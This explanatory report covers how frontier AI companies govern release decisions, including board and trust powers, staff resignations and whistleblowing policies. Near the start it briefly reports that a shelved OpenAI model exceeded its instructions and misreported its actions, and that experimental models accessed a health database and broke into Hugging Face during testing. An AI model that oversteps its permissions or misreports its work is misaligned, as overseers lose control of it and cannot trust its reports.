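OpenAI confirmed its decision not to release the model only after The Wall Street Journal had reported it (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). Jain gave no score that the model had to reach, so outsiders can't tell whether it failed narrowly or badly, or whether OpenAI set the standard before seeing the results. Neither Rai nor Ray says who made the final decision, so it is unclear whether Jain's team can block a launch or only advise against one.

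OpenAI gave up a major launch shortly before its annual developer conference, but the delay was short. It released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November (Mowshowitz, *AI #195*). The review worked if OpenAI had repaired the faults by then, but the earlier decision would mean very little if it had lowered its standards instead. Outsiders could tell which happened by comparing the two models' results on the same tests. OpenAI stated in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that its stricter requirements were slowing its releases, which is consistent with its having repaired the faults but does not prove it.

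OpenAI also had ordinary business reasons to wait. Customers do not want an agent that exceeds its instructions and then misreports what it did. The company was already under scrutiny because one of its experimental models had got into an Australian health database, and Altman had just joined calls for a slower pace. Releasing a model known to be deceptive would have been hard to defend that month.

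Shelving a release is also a smaller step than pausing development. Jain said that OpenAI sets a particularly high standard for models it releases to users, which suggests a lower standard for models that only its staff use. The Hugging Face break-in happened during testing, before any release.

### Can a company revise a promise and still be believed?

The pause commitment is the hardest of the five cases to judge, because Anthropic revised it openly and gave reasons. Some people saw this as honesty, while others concluded that the promise had never bound anyone.

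Anthropic's openness is good evidence for trusting what it says about the present, as distinct from what it promises for the future. A company concerned only with its image would have kept quiet about the pressures on its risk assessments that Karnofsky described. Anthropic also considered keeping the promise and quietly defining the next level of safeguards so loosely that it would always comply, but rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy. An outsider therefore has somewhat more reason to believe its next Risk Report.

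The revision weakens the second kind of trust. The pause commitment mattered most if rivals went ahead without adequate safeguards, and Anthropic withdrew it because they might. The company cannot say it failed to foresee this, because it had rejected the same excuse in 2023. It can more plausibly say it did not foresee how ambiguous its tests would be or how far American politics would turn against regulation, but people value a commitment because it is supposed to survive such disappointments.

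Karnofsky objects that if critics treat every revision as a betrayal, companies will keep bad rules or stop promising anything ambitious. Mowshowitz replies that public anger was the only penalty the promise carried. A capable company can nearly always find good reasons for a revision, so that penalty disappears if outsiders excuse any revision that comes with them.

A business may have good reasons to break a contract, and a court will often let it do so, but it still has to compensate the other side. Similarly, Anthropic may have been right to drop a promise it was not going to keep, but outsiders are still right to give less weight to its next promise about a distant and costly event. Amodei should recognise this standard. In a Bloomberg interview, *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), he cited distrust and dishonesty as reasons for leaving OpenAI and stressed that cooperation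 on AI needs trustworthy people.

The policy did bind Anthropic to some extent. It pushed Anthropic to build its level 3 safeguards, which took a lot of work across the company and annoyed some customers. Anthropic kept the promise despite the effort and inconvenience, but withdrew it when keeping it threatened its competitive position. Outsiders can reasonably expect the new commitments to hold until they pose a similar threat.

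A notice period would make such promises more dependable. In 2023, Anthropic promised to publish changes to its safety policy before they took effect, but version 3.4 allows it to publish them on the same day. It could instead promise to announce any change that weakens the policy a year before it takes effect. Employees, customers and legislators would then have time to respond. If that rule had applied in February 2026, the old pause commitment would still have been in force when Anthropic announced in November that it had met its threshold for AI research.

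Karnofsky would probably answer that a year is a long time to be stuck with a bad rule. That is a real drawback, and a company could reduce it by choosing a shorter period or allowing exceptions that an independent body approves. But if a company can withdraw a promise the day it becomes inconvenient, the promise is closer to a forecast of what the company will do than to a commitment.

### The five decisions side by side

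The companies gave up something in the last three cases, but none of those decisions required them to fall behind their rivals for long.

| Decision | What the company had said | Could outsiders check? | Who decided | Cost to the company | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's computing pledge, 2023–24 | 20% of secured computing power over four years | No, only through leaks | Senior managers, including McGrew and Murati | Little beyond its reputation, since it did not deliver | Vague terms, scarce chips, Sutskever's lost influence |
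| Anthropic's pause commitment, 2026 | It would pause if safeguards were not ready | Yes, for the wording; hardly, for the thresholds | The board, on a proposal from management | Trust in its later promises | Rivals, ambiguous tests, commercial pressure |
| Anthropic's refusal to the Pentagon, 2026 | No mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons | Yes, the government confirmed it | Amodei, publicly | A contract worth up to $200 million and other business | Loyalty of staff, publicity |
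| Restricted release of Mythos, 2026 | Nothing binding on hacking | Partly, through Epoch AI's review | Anthropic's leaders | About two months of general sales | Publicity, limited computing power, legal risk |
| Shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 | Deception would be a reason to block a launch | Partly, as the standard is not public | Not disclosed | A launch delayed by weeks | An unreliable product, public scrutiny |

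## Can a board or trust overrule a chief executive?

Of those five decisions, only the end of Anthropic's pause commitment publicly involved a board, and the directors sided with management. Directors can also refuse, because they appoint a company's chief executive and can normally dismiss that person at any time. OpenAI's directors dismissed their chief executive in November 2023 and agreed to reinstate him within a week, which is the best evidence so far of what happens when a board overrules the leader of a frontier AI company.

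### Five days in November 2023

OpenAI started as a non-profit in 2015 and later set up a company to raise money. The non-profit's directors controlled the company. According to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes*, they had no duty to increase profits for shareholders, and Altman had helped design this arrangement to protect the work from market pressure.

In the autumn of 2023, OpenAI's board had six members. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever worked at the company. The outside directors were the entrepreneur Tasha McCauley; Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora; and Helen Toner, a co-author of CSET's report on costly signals. That report had compared OpenAI's launch of ChatGPT unfavourably with Anthropic's decision to hold Claude back, and The New York Times reported that Altman had reproached Toner for it.

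On Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the outside directors dismissed Altman. They said he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board" but gave no examples. They also removed Brockman as chair, and he resigned from the company.

Microsoft had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI and supplied its computing power. Over the weekend, Microsoft and other investors pressed the directors to take Altman back. The directors appointed an outsider, Emmett Shear, as interim chief executive instead, and Microsoft offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any colleagues who wanted to follow them. Nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. Sutskever signed it too, and said he regretted his part in the dismissal.

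Altman returned as chief executive five days after the board removed him. Of the four directors who had voted to remove him, Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board and only D'Angelo stayed.

People still disagree about how far safety concerns led to Altman's dismissal. Gioino (2026) writes in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* that they were reportedly part of the reason. The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. According to the summary that OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm blamed a breakdown in trust, not worries about product safety or the pace of development, and found that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. OpenAI did not publish the full report, so outsiders can't check the reasoning. The two accounts may conflict less than they seem to, because directors who doubt what a chief executive tells them will also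 doubt what he says about safety.

### Why the directors lost

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (Harvard Law Review, 2025) argues that investors and employees can defeat a board that puts its mission first, whatever its legal powers. A frontier AI company needs money, computing power and skilled researchers. If the people who provide these prefer growth, they can take them elsewhere, leaving the directors in control of a company that can no longer do much.

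In 2017, the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales used the term "amoral drift" for the way decent shareholders can end up with a company that behaves badly. Suppose a million people each own one $100 share in a careful company, and a buyer who would run it carelessly offers $110 a share. Each shareholder would feel the resulting harm to the public as badly as a loss of $30, so a sale would leave each of them with the equivalent of $80. They would all do better if they all refused. But a single refusal costs the person who refuses $10 and has almost no effect on whether the sale goes through, so each of them sells.

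Many of the OpenAI employees asked to sign the letter supporting Altman held shares in the company, which investors valued at more than $80 billion, and his dismissal threatened that value. One engineer who refused to sign could not have saved the board's decision, and would have annoyed nearly all of their colleagues. Staff support for Altman was therefore weaker than the number of signatures suggests, although OpenAI's lawyers later cited that number in court.

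Many employees surely signed because they trusted Altman or thought the directors had acted recklessly. The directors gave employees little reason to think otherwise, since they never explained what Altman had been less than candid about. If the directors had published their evidence on the first day, they might have kept the support of some staff, but the company would still have depended on Microsoft for computing power.

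### What became public in 2026

More of that evidence emerged in April 2026, when The New Yorker published an investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. It drew on memos that Sutskever, Amodei and others had compiled while working at OpenAI. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026) quotes the magazine's description of the memos as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations". Some directors had read them as proof that Altman could not be trusted with such an important job.

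Weeks later, a lawsuit by Musk went to trial in Oakland, California. Musk, who had helped to found OpenAI, claimed that Altman and Brockman had broken an agreement to keep it a non-profit. He wanted $150 billion in damages to go to a charitable trust. After three weeks of testimony, nine jurors took about two hours to decide that Musk had sued too late. The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, agreed and dismissed the claims. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) notes that the jury did not rule on the merits. The verdict therefore doesn't settle whether Altman was dishonest.

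Several of the people involved testified under oath at the trial. The Standard carried a Reuters account of their testimony, which the table lists alongside the other kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | Kind of evidence | What it supports | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murati's memo to Altman, September 2022 | A document from the time | "Constant panic" at OpenAI was causing "chaos and churn" | It criticises his management more than his honesty |
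| Murati's deposition | Sworn testimony | Altman was "not always" honest and set executives against one another | She later founded a competing company |
| Sutskever's testimony | Sworn testimony | He collected examples of Altman's failings for over a year | He signed the letter for Altman's return and later founded a competitor |
| Testimony of Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI official | Sworn testimony | Altman was honest in all their direct dealings | He works for OpenAI |
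| Testimony of Bret Taylor, OpenAI's chair | Sworn testimony | Altman was open about his conflicts of interest | He joined the board after the crisis |
| The memos in The New Yorker | Reporting on documents | Senior colleagues distrusted Altman well before 2023 | Amodei and Sutskever now run competitors |
| Musk's claim of a broken agreement | Allegation | Nothing yet, since the court never decided it | He owns a competitor |

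Musk's lawyer counted eight witnesses, including Musk, who had said that Altman misled people or lied. They were not eight independent sources. Sutskever said in an earlier deposition that screenshots in his memo had come from Murati, so their complaints overlap. Altman testified that he believed he was "an honest and trustworthy businessperson". After documents showed that he held billions of dollars of investments in companies that dealt with OpenAI, he also said that he generally stepped aside from decisions in which he had a conflict.

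Murati's evidence about a safety review is the most relevant to who can overrule a chief executive. In the Wall Street Journal's 2025 account of the dispute, Altman told Murati that OpenAI's lawyers did not think a new model, GPT-4 Turbo, had to go before the safety board that OpenAI shared with Microsoft. She asked the company's top lawyer, who said he had given no such advice. Altman may have misunderstood what he had heard. But if Murati had not checked, the model could have skipped its review without anyone openly overruling the reviewers.

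A company's board can also be left uninformed. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, said in 2024 that the board had learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter. A board gets most of its information about the company from the chief executive, so its power to overrule him depends on having other sources.

### Who can stop a release at OpenAI now?

In October 2025, OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. OpenAI's non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints every member of the company's board. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can veto safety-related decisions.

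The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities in those states, influenced these terms. Under Delaware's conditions, the committee can halt a release even if the model meets OpenAI's own risk thresholds. The conditions also require the company's directors to ignore shareholders' financial interests when deciding safety and security questions, whereas directors of a public benefit corporation usually only have to balance those interests against others.

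On paper, Altman and his managers could therefore have withdrawn GPT-6.1 Astra, the committee could have vetoed it, and the board could have ordered Altman to wait or dismissed him. The Foundation could also have replaced directors who refused to act. OpenAI has not disclosed which of them stopped the planned launch. If the committee did, its veto has already worked once, but if managers shelved the model themselves, outsiders don't know whether the committee would have vetoed it.

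Jesse Fried, a professor at Harvard Law School, doubts that the new arrangement changes much. He told Gioino that the guardians of OpenAI's mission are no more constrained than the directors were in 2023. He thinks they are unlikely to do anything drastic soon, because Altman selected the current board, which includes nearly every director of the Foundation. Fried somewhat overstates Altman's control, since the departing directors negotiated over who would replace them. But the overlap is a weakness, because a director who approves a launch date at a company meeting may later have to judge, as a guardian of the charity, whether that launch is safe.

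OpenAI also dropped the word "safely" from its mission statement during the restructuring. Fried thinks this matters little, because the attorneys general still require the Foundation to attend to safety. He is more concerned that OpenAI could ask them to relax the agreement if its structure hindered a share listing. Investors would then have weakened the check without voting on it.

### How Anthropic's trust works

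Amodei and his co-founders had left OpenAI before its crisis and designed a different arrangement for Anthropic. In 2023, investors and clients asked Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same crisis could happen there. TIME reports that he told them it could not.

Anthropic has been a public benefit corporation from early on, with the stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. Delaware law lets only shareholders sue over how directors balance this purpose against profit, and in a listed company they need to hold at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. A member of the public harmed by Claude could not use this law to enforce the purpose.

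Anthropic therefore added the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that holds Class T shares. These shares have almost no financial value but let the trustees elect some of the company's directors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, the lawyers who designed the arrangement, explains that the trustees would first elect one of five directors, then two and finally three, as time passed or the company raised more money.

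Anthropic picked the first trustees, and the trustees now choose their own successors after consulting the company. They serve one-year terms. They get advance notice of certain major decisions and can ask for any information reasonably suited to their purpose, though the company may withhold some, such as customers' confidential data. When Anthropic announced that Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, had joined the Trust, it said that trustees own no shares in the company and are paid only for their time. They therefore have much less to lose financially than OpenAI's employees did in 2023.

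The trustees cannot dismiss Amodei. An Anthropic spokesperson said so in TheWrap's 2023 article *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*, and NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* finds no such power in the company's 2026 listing documents. If the trustees wanted to stop a release that Amodei supported, they would first have to persuade the directors they had elected. If that failed, they could remove those directors and elect others, who could dismiss Amodei or order him to wait. That might take weeks, and the company could release the model in an afternoon, before the new directors were in place.

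The trustees' majority is also less secure than it sounds. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that directors appointed by the Trust had become a majority of the board when Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, joined. Jay Kreps, another of the Trust's directors, left in May. Kingston, a professor of business ethics, then counted three directors appointed by the Trust and three others. He thought it likely that Anthropic had counted its president, Daniela Amodei, among the Trust's directors in April. If so, any majority against Dario Amodei might have needed the vote of Daniela, his sister.

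Kingston also asked whose outlook the trustees represent. Anthropic's announcement listed Bernanke alongside Neil Buddy Shah, who works in global health, Richard Fontaine, a national security specialist, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a legal scholar. Kingston later counted only three, not including Cuéllar, although the original design provided for five. None of the three specializes in keeping AI systems under human control, as the former trustee Paul Christiano does. The trustees may take the danger seriously, since Bernanke has endorsed a book arguing that superintelligence would kill everyone. But they would have to rely on others to judge the technical evidence.

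### The vote that can end the Trust

Anthropic's shareholders can change or end the Trust without the trustees' consent if a large enough majority agrees. Morley and colleagues call this "a kind of failsafe" that protects shareholders, and explain that the required majority grows over time as the technology becomes more powerful.

*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, by Zach Stein-Perlman, argued that Anthropic had not shown that the trustees could act against shareholders' wishes. After obtaining the company's charter, he wrote in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, on his website AI Lab Watch, that much of the shareholders' power over the Trust probably came from a separate agreement, which Anthropic had not published. That agreement lets certain large, long-standing shareholders enforce the Trust's terms, and the Trust's power depends heavily on what those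 shareholders can demand.

Fried thinks the failsafe is the design's best feature. He and Idan Reiter, a doctoral candidate at Harvard Law School, explain why in a 2026 paper, *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*. They study "mission guardians", people inside a for-profit company who can override its investors to serve a purpose. By their count, only OpenAI, Anthropic and the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's have ever had them.

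When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it accepted a board of independent directors who chose their own successors and could protect the brand's social mission. In 2021, these directors refused to renew the licence of the company that sold the ice cream in Israel. Several American states sold pension-fund holdings in Unilever, and investors sued. In 2022, Unilever overrode the directors and gave the Israeli company permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories it controls, an outcome the directors had tried to prevent but had helped to bring about. Unilever later separated its ice-cream business from the rest of the group.

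Guardians whom investors can't remove may go too far and provoke a reaction that destroys their influence. Fried and Reiter argue that this happened at OpenAI, since Altman stayed and the directors and researchers most concerned about safety left. Guardians who know that investors can remove them will push more gently and may achieve more.

This theory rests on only three companies, and the Ben & Jerry's case is less clear than it seems. Gioino reports that Unilever's shares fell by more than a fifth in the six months after the boycott began, but those months include January 2022, when investors reacted badly to Unilever's attempt to buy a large consumer-health business. And no one can know how safe OpenAI would be now if its directors had never acted.

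A larger problem is that the theory works best for small disagreements. Removable guardians can probably win a two-week delay for more testing, because few investors would fight over it. But if the guardians tried to stop a model that brings in most of the company's revenue, investors would have the strongest reason to remove them, and this may also be when the public needs them most. The Harvard Law Review's argument raises the same worry, since investors and employees who can't vote the guardians out may still leave.

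### What the share listing changed

Fried's view of the failsafe appeared on the same day in June 2026 that Anthropic confidentially filed its first listing documents, which gave the founders no special voting power. A later draft added that power, according to The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026), and this changed who could overrule the Trust.

The new power comes from a single share, Class F, held by a company that seven of Anthropic's founders own. It carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, however many ordinary shares Anthropic sells. The founders decide by majority how to use it, so any four of them can control the result, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out. If they can't reach a majority, the share's votes generally follow those of ordinary shareholders, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*. Amodei has one of the seven founder votes, so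 he needs at least three other founders to agree with him.

The founders' share decides the elections for the board seats that the Trust does not fill, and it also affects the failsafe. Suppose, for illustration, that ending the Trust took 75% of all votes. Outside investors, with at most 49.9%, could not end it without the founders, while the founders could end it with about half of the investors' votes. The real rules also involve Class E, a class of shares that gives employees a vote on a few matters. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders and employees can together overrule the Trust.

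If he is right, trustees who opposed Amodei would have to worry more about his co-founders and staff than about Wall Street. This protects the company's mission from impatient investors, which is what Anthropic says it wants, but gives much less protection against the founders. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* quotes the company's explanation that they are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". An independent trust was supposed to make such assurances about character less necessary.

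The founders' years of working together count in their favor, as does their pledge to give 80% of their shares to charity, which reduces what they personally gain from a high share price. Four people are also harder to win over than one. But unlike the trustees, the founders have money at stake. In the listing, they sold more than 23 million shares, worth about $1.9 billion at the offer price.

The founders' power has no fixed end date. It starts to lapse if fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 days in a row, and Anthropic cancels the share 450 days later. The Trust would then keep its right to choose most of the board, and ordinary shareholders would decide the rest. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* adds that directors would then serve staggered three-year terms, which makes it harder for a hostile buyer to take over the board quickly.

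Anthropic has warned investors that it may put its mission before their returns, for example by delaying or abandoning a product. The warning is easy to write, but it has some legal value. If Anthropic does put its mission first, shareholders who bought after reading the warning will find it harder to complain that the company misled them.

The Trust did not put investors off. Anthropic sold its shares at $83, above its planned range, and they closed at $97.17 on the first day, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). Buyers may think that careful development will make the company more valuable, or they may expect that the Trust will never stop it from making money, and the price can't show which.

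### Companies that answer to a founder or a parent

Meta has no mission guardians. Mark Zuckerberg's shares carry ten votes each, giving him a majority of the votes although he owns a much smaller part of the company. Directors can advise him to delay a model, but he can replace any who try to force him. Other shareholders have little influence. Meta spent years resisting shareholders who tried to raise children's safety at its annual meetings, before it reached a settlement over the issue that could cost up to $18 billion. Shareholders have now gone to court over a change to Meta's share structure that would preserve Zuckerberg's control.

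Such control can also protect a cautious decision. When Meta held back its Muse system for several months, no investor could have dismissed Zuckerberg for the delay. A founder with a majority of votes can keep a promise for as long as he wants, but nobody inside the company can make him keep it if he changes his mind. Outsiders therefore have to judge Zuckerberg's intentions. With OpenAI, they also have to judge whether Altman would be allowed to act on his.

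Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, whose founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together hold about half of the votes. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that DeepMind's leaders had spent years negotiating for a separate legal structure, partly because they thought a single company should not control powerful AI, and that Google had turned them down. Koray Kavukcuoglu can therefore hold back a model only while Alphabet's managers accept the delay. They could also stop a release he wanted, but as executives of a listed company they have the usual reasons to prefer an early launch.

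### Checks below the board

Most decisions about a model never reach a board, so much depends on whether anyone lower down can refuse. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a Safety Advisory Group of employees reviews the evidence on a model's dangerous abilities and recommends what to do. The company's leaders can reject its advice, and the Safety and Security Committee can review their decisions. An advisory group still has some influence, because leaders who ignore a written warning will look reckless if something goes wrong. But its members work for the people they advise, and outsiders can't see how often the leaders follow their advice.

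Banks and other high-risk businesses often have an executive risk officer, a senior manager whose main job is to find and limit dangers. Stelling and colleagues found only one company, Anthropic, that described such a role in detail. Anthropic calls this person the Responsible Scaling Officer. Sam McCandlish held the role first, followed by Jared Kaplan, who is also the company's chief science officer. Both are founders and belong to the group of seven that controls the Class F share.

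A founder has advantages in this job. Kaplan understands the models, and Amodei can't easily ignore or dismiss him. But he is also responsible for making the models better and has a large financial stake in their success. A risk officer with no research targets and no shares would feel less of the pressure to judge a model harmless that Karnofsky described, but might also know less and have less influence.

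Anthropic's board also has a safety and risk committee, which could support a risk officer against the chief executive. At the time of the listing, the committee's two members were Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Narasimhan's experience is relevant because a drug company can't sell a medicine until regulators have examined its trials. Neither member specialises in AI, so they too would depend on employees to tell them when something was wrong.

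American rules for large banks partly address this problem by requiring the chief risk officer to report directly to the board's risk committee as well as to the chief executive. An AI company could copy this and also require the committee's consent to dismiss the officer. The rule helps only if somebody holds the job, and Silicon Valley Bank had no chief risk officer for about eight months of 2022, the year before it collapsed.

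## What happens to employees who object?

A risk officer or a board committee can act only on what employees are willing to report. Employees see things that outsiders don't, such as whether reviewers got the time the policy required and whether a bad test result delayed a launch. When an employee objects in public, outsiders get evidence that the company's publications rarely contain.

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that people who think an organisation is getting worse can leave (exit) or complain to try to change it (voice). Loyalty, their attachment to the organisation, makes them slower to leave. It can also strengthen voice, since people who intend to stay have a reason to push for improvements. But leaders pay more attention to critics who might leave, and the people who care most about quality are often the first to leave.

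Hirschman also noticed that leaving an organization doesn't always protect people from what it does. Someone with an unreliable car can switch to another brand, but a researcher who quits an AI company would still suffer if its model caused a catastrophe. That gives the researcher a strong reason to keep objecting from outside.

### Exit: Jan Leike and Jacob Coxon

When Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, he wrote on X that he had disagreed with its leaders about the company's core priorities "for quite some time", according to The American Bazaar. He also complained that his Superalignment team had struggled to get computing power. Altman replied that Leike was right that OpenAI had a lot more to do.

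Leike joined Anthropic within weeks and now leads safety research there. The move gave him a commercial reason to criticise OpenAI. It also fits his complaint, because he took the same kind of work to a company where he presumably expected more support.

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British mathematician, announced on X on 8 September 2026 that he was leaving Anthropic and the AI industry. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, only the last four months at Anthropic. He worked on pretraining, the first stage of building a model, in which it learns from huge amounts of text, images and code. Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop* that his post had more than 115 million views by the next day.

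Coxon wrote that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives" by racing to build self-improving superintelligence. NDTV's *'AI Could Kill Us All By Decade-End'* quotes him as saying that many people at OpenAI had not grasped how much was at stake. He wrote that people at Anthropic understood the stakes but believed nobody else would act responsibly, so they had to build superintelligence first.

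Coxon also alleged that many executives and senior researchers tone down their fears for the press but express them in private. Critics often make the opposite accusation, that AI leaders exaggerate the danger to advertise their products.

He did not accuse Anthropic of breaking its safety rules. He told Mills that he had not seen the company compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he expected the race to push companies to cut corners or skip steps in oversight. He described Anthropic's safety efforts as sincere in an interview with The Wall Street Journal, as relayed by the Greek news site Reporter.gr. But he no longer believed that any company could responsibly build AI that outperforms people at a wide range of tasks unless governments intervened or the whole industry slowed down.

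Two senior researchers at Anthropic then publicly agreed with much of this. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science work, wrote that Coxon was correct and put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. He also admitted that Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). He considered the risk from present models low. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees tend to be more worried and that many staff "desperately want to slow down".

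Anthropic and OpenAI did not immediately respond to the Associated Press, according to its report *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (MPR News, 2026). *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic* (Hindustan Times) reports that Amodei later said he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed. Others in the industry suspected a coordinated campaign for regulation that would favour the largest companies. Coxon said he decided to leave on his own and then sought advice from friends and people who work on AI safety. Some of them helped spread his message.

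### What a resignation proves

Money is a poor explanation for what Coxon did. Anthropic's employees have to stay for six months before their first shares vest, or become theirs to keep. Coxon left two months too early and gave up all of his. He still owns shares in OpenAI, which might gain value if Anthropic were damaged, but he criticised OpenAI at least as harshly. The temporary ban on improving models that he thought might be necessary would also probably hurt both companies' share prices.

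Coxon's sacrifice is good evidence that he was sincere, but it can't show that he is right about the future, since a sincere person may misjudge the chance of a catastrophe. He knew directly about his colleagues' fears, and Hubinger and Marks confirmed his description of them under their own names. His claim that competition will force companies to cut corners is a reasonable prediction, but he had no example of it from his four months at Anthropic.

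A single resignation is also weak evidence of how most employees feel. Suppose a company has 4,000 employees and only 1% think it is reckless. If each of those 40 people has a 5% chance of resigning publicly in a given year, there is an 87% chance that at least one will. Outsiders should give more weight to several people from the same team making the same specific complaint, as happened with OpenAI's computing pledge.

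Anthropic had at least one other objector, Joe Benton, who had been on the British mathematics team with Coxon as a teenager. Benton left the company's safety team in late August for METR, which evaluates AI models. He later wrote that companies were racing to build machines much smarter than people and that "we may not survive this".

Marks wrote that he works at Anthropic because he hopes his research will make the worst outcomes less likely, and it may well do so. He and Coxon largely agree about the danger but disagree about whether working inside a frontier company reduces it. It isn't very reassuring when nobody resigns, because employees may be waiting for shares to vest or may have signed agreements that would stop them from saying why they left.

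### Voice: agreements that keep former staff quiet

For years, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise it. The news site Vox reported in May 2024 that the company had warned them they could lose shares they had already earned if they refused. The agreement also barred them from mentioning that it existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance, refused to sign, although he expected this to cost him most of his family's wealth.

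Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares, that he had not known about the provision allowing it to, and that he was embarrassed by it. Vox then published company documents, signed by Altman, that contained the provision. He may have signed them without reading closely, but employees could hardly have known that he would not use the power. OpenAI dropped the terms that month and released former employees from their promises, unless the company had made the same promise to them.

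While the agreements were in force, outsiders had little reason to treat the silence of OpenAI's former staff as approval, because frightened employees would have been as silent as satisfied ones.

In June 2024, 11 current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Six of the 13 withheld their names. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were inadequate because those laws focus on illegal conduct, and many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated.

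They asked companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticism about risks, to set up an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and independent experts, to support open criticism, and not to punish employees who go public after other channels have failed. The last request is the hardest for a company to accept, because an employee may misjudge whether the internal process has failed and publish something dangerous. OpenAI replied that it agreed that debate is important and that it already had an anonymous hotline.

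Anthropic publicly renounced non-disparagement clauses in severance agreements in July 2024. Meta, by contrast, took a former employee to arbitration over one. Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of global public policy at Facebook, signed the agreement when she left and later wrote a critical memoir, *Careless People*. According to the Future of Life Institute, an emergency ruling forbade her to promote the book or disparage the company, and she faces a penalty of $50,000 for each breach.

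Meta has called the book false and defamatory. The ruling enforced a promise of silence but did not decide whether the author's claims are true. Although the memoir is not mainly about AI safety, an AI researcher at Meta who is thinking about speaking out would still notice what happened to her.

By July 2026, employees were objecting in far larger numbers. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support international work on tools for deliberately controlling the pace of automated AI research. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, were among those who signed (Metz and Ghaffary, *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*). OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the statement, and Meta declined to comment (Gold, *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, 2026).

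The statement is good evidence that worry about the pace of AI is common inside these companies. It is much weaker evidence that employees can safely oppose their leaders, because an Anthropic engineer who signed it was agreeing with the chief executive. The signatories also asked nothing of their own employers, though John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI now at Thinking Machines, added a comment asking companies to start designing such tools before the government got involved.

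### What the whistleblowing policies offer

An employee who would rather not go public needs a safe way to report a problem inside the company or to a regulator. For its summer 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute scored nine companies' whistleblowing policies on 29 criteria drawn mostly from international standards.

| Part of the policy (scored from 0 to 10) | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta |
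|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may report, and through which channels | 8 | 8 | 6 | 7 |
| Protection against retaliation | 7 | 7 | 8 | 6 |
| How the company investigates reports | 3 | 6 | 5 | 2 |
| Checks on whether the system works | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Coverage of AI safety concerns | 10 | 6 | 9 | 8 |
| Overall | 5.7 | 5.4 | 5.6 | 4.7 |

xAI scored 1.0 overall and the other four companies 0.5 or less. The Institute gave no points where it found no information, so a low score may mean that a company has a policy and keeps it private. Only Anthropic and OpenAI had published theirs in full.

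The companies do best at inviting reports and worst at showing what happens after a report is made. Anthropic's policy explicitly covers breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy and lets an anonymous employee exchange messages with investigators. But it scored zero for deadlines, while OpenAI got full marks for acknowledging a report within seven days and giving feedback within three months. None of the nine companies earned a point for measuring how well its system works or monitoring for retaliation in the year after a case closes. Microsoft, Siemens and Volkswagen already publish yearly figures on whistleblowing, so frontier AI companies probably could too.

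Complaints about senior leaders are the hardest test of such a system. OpenAI and Google scored full marks for having a separate channel for them, and Anthropic and Meta scored zero. Meta told the Institute that it was developing a way to report breaches of its safety framework, and that all such reports would go to its chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, among others. Wang would therefore receive any report that he had broken the framework himself.

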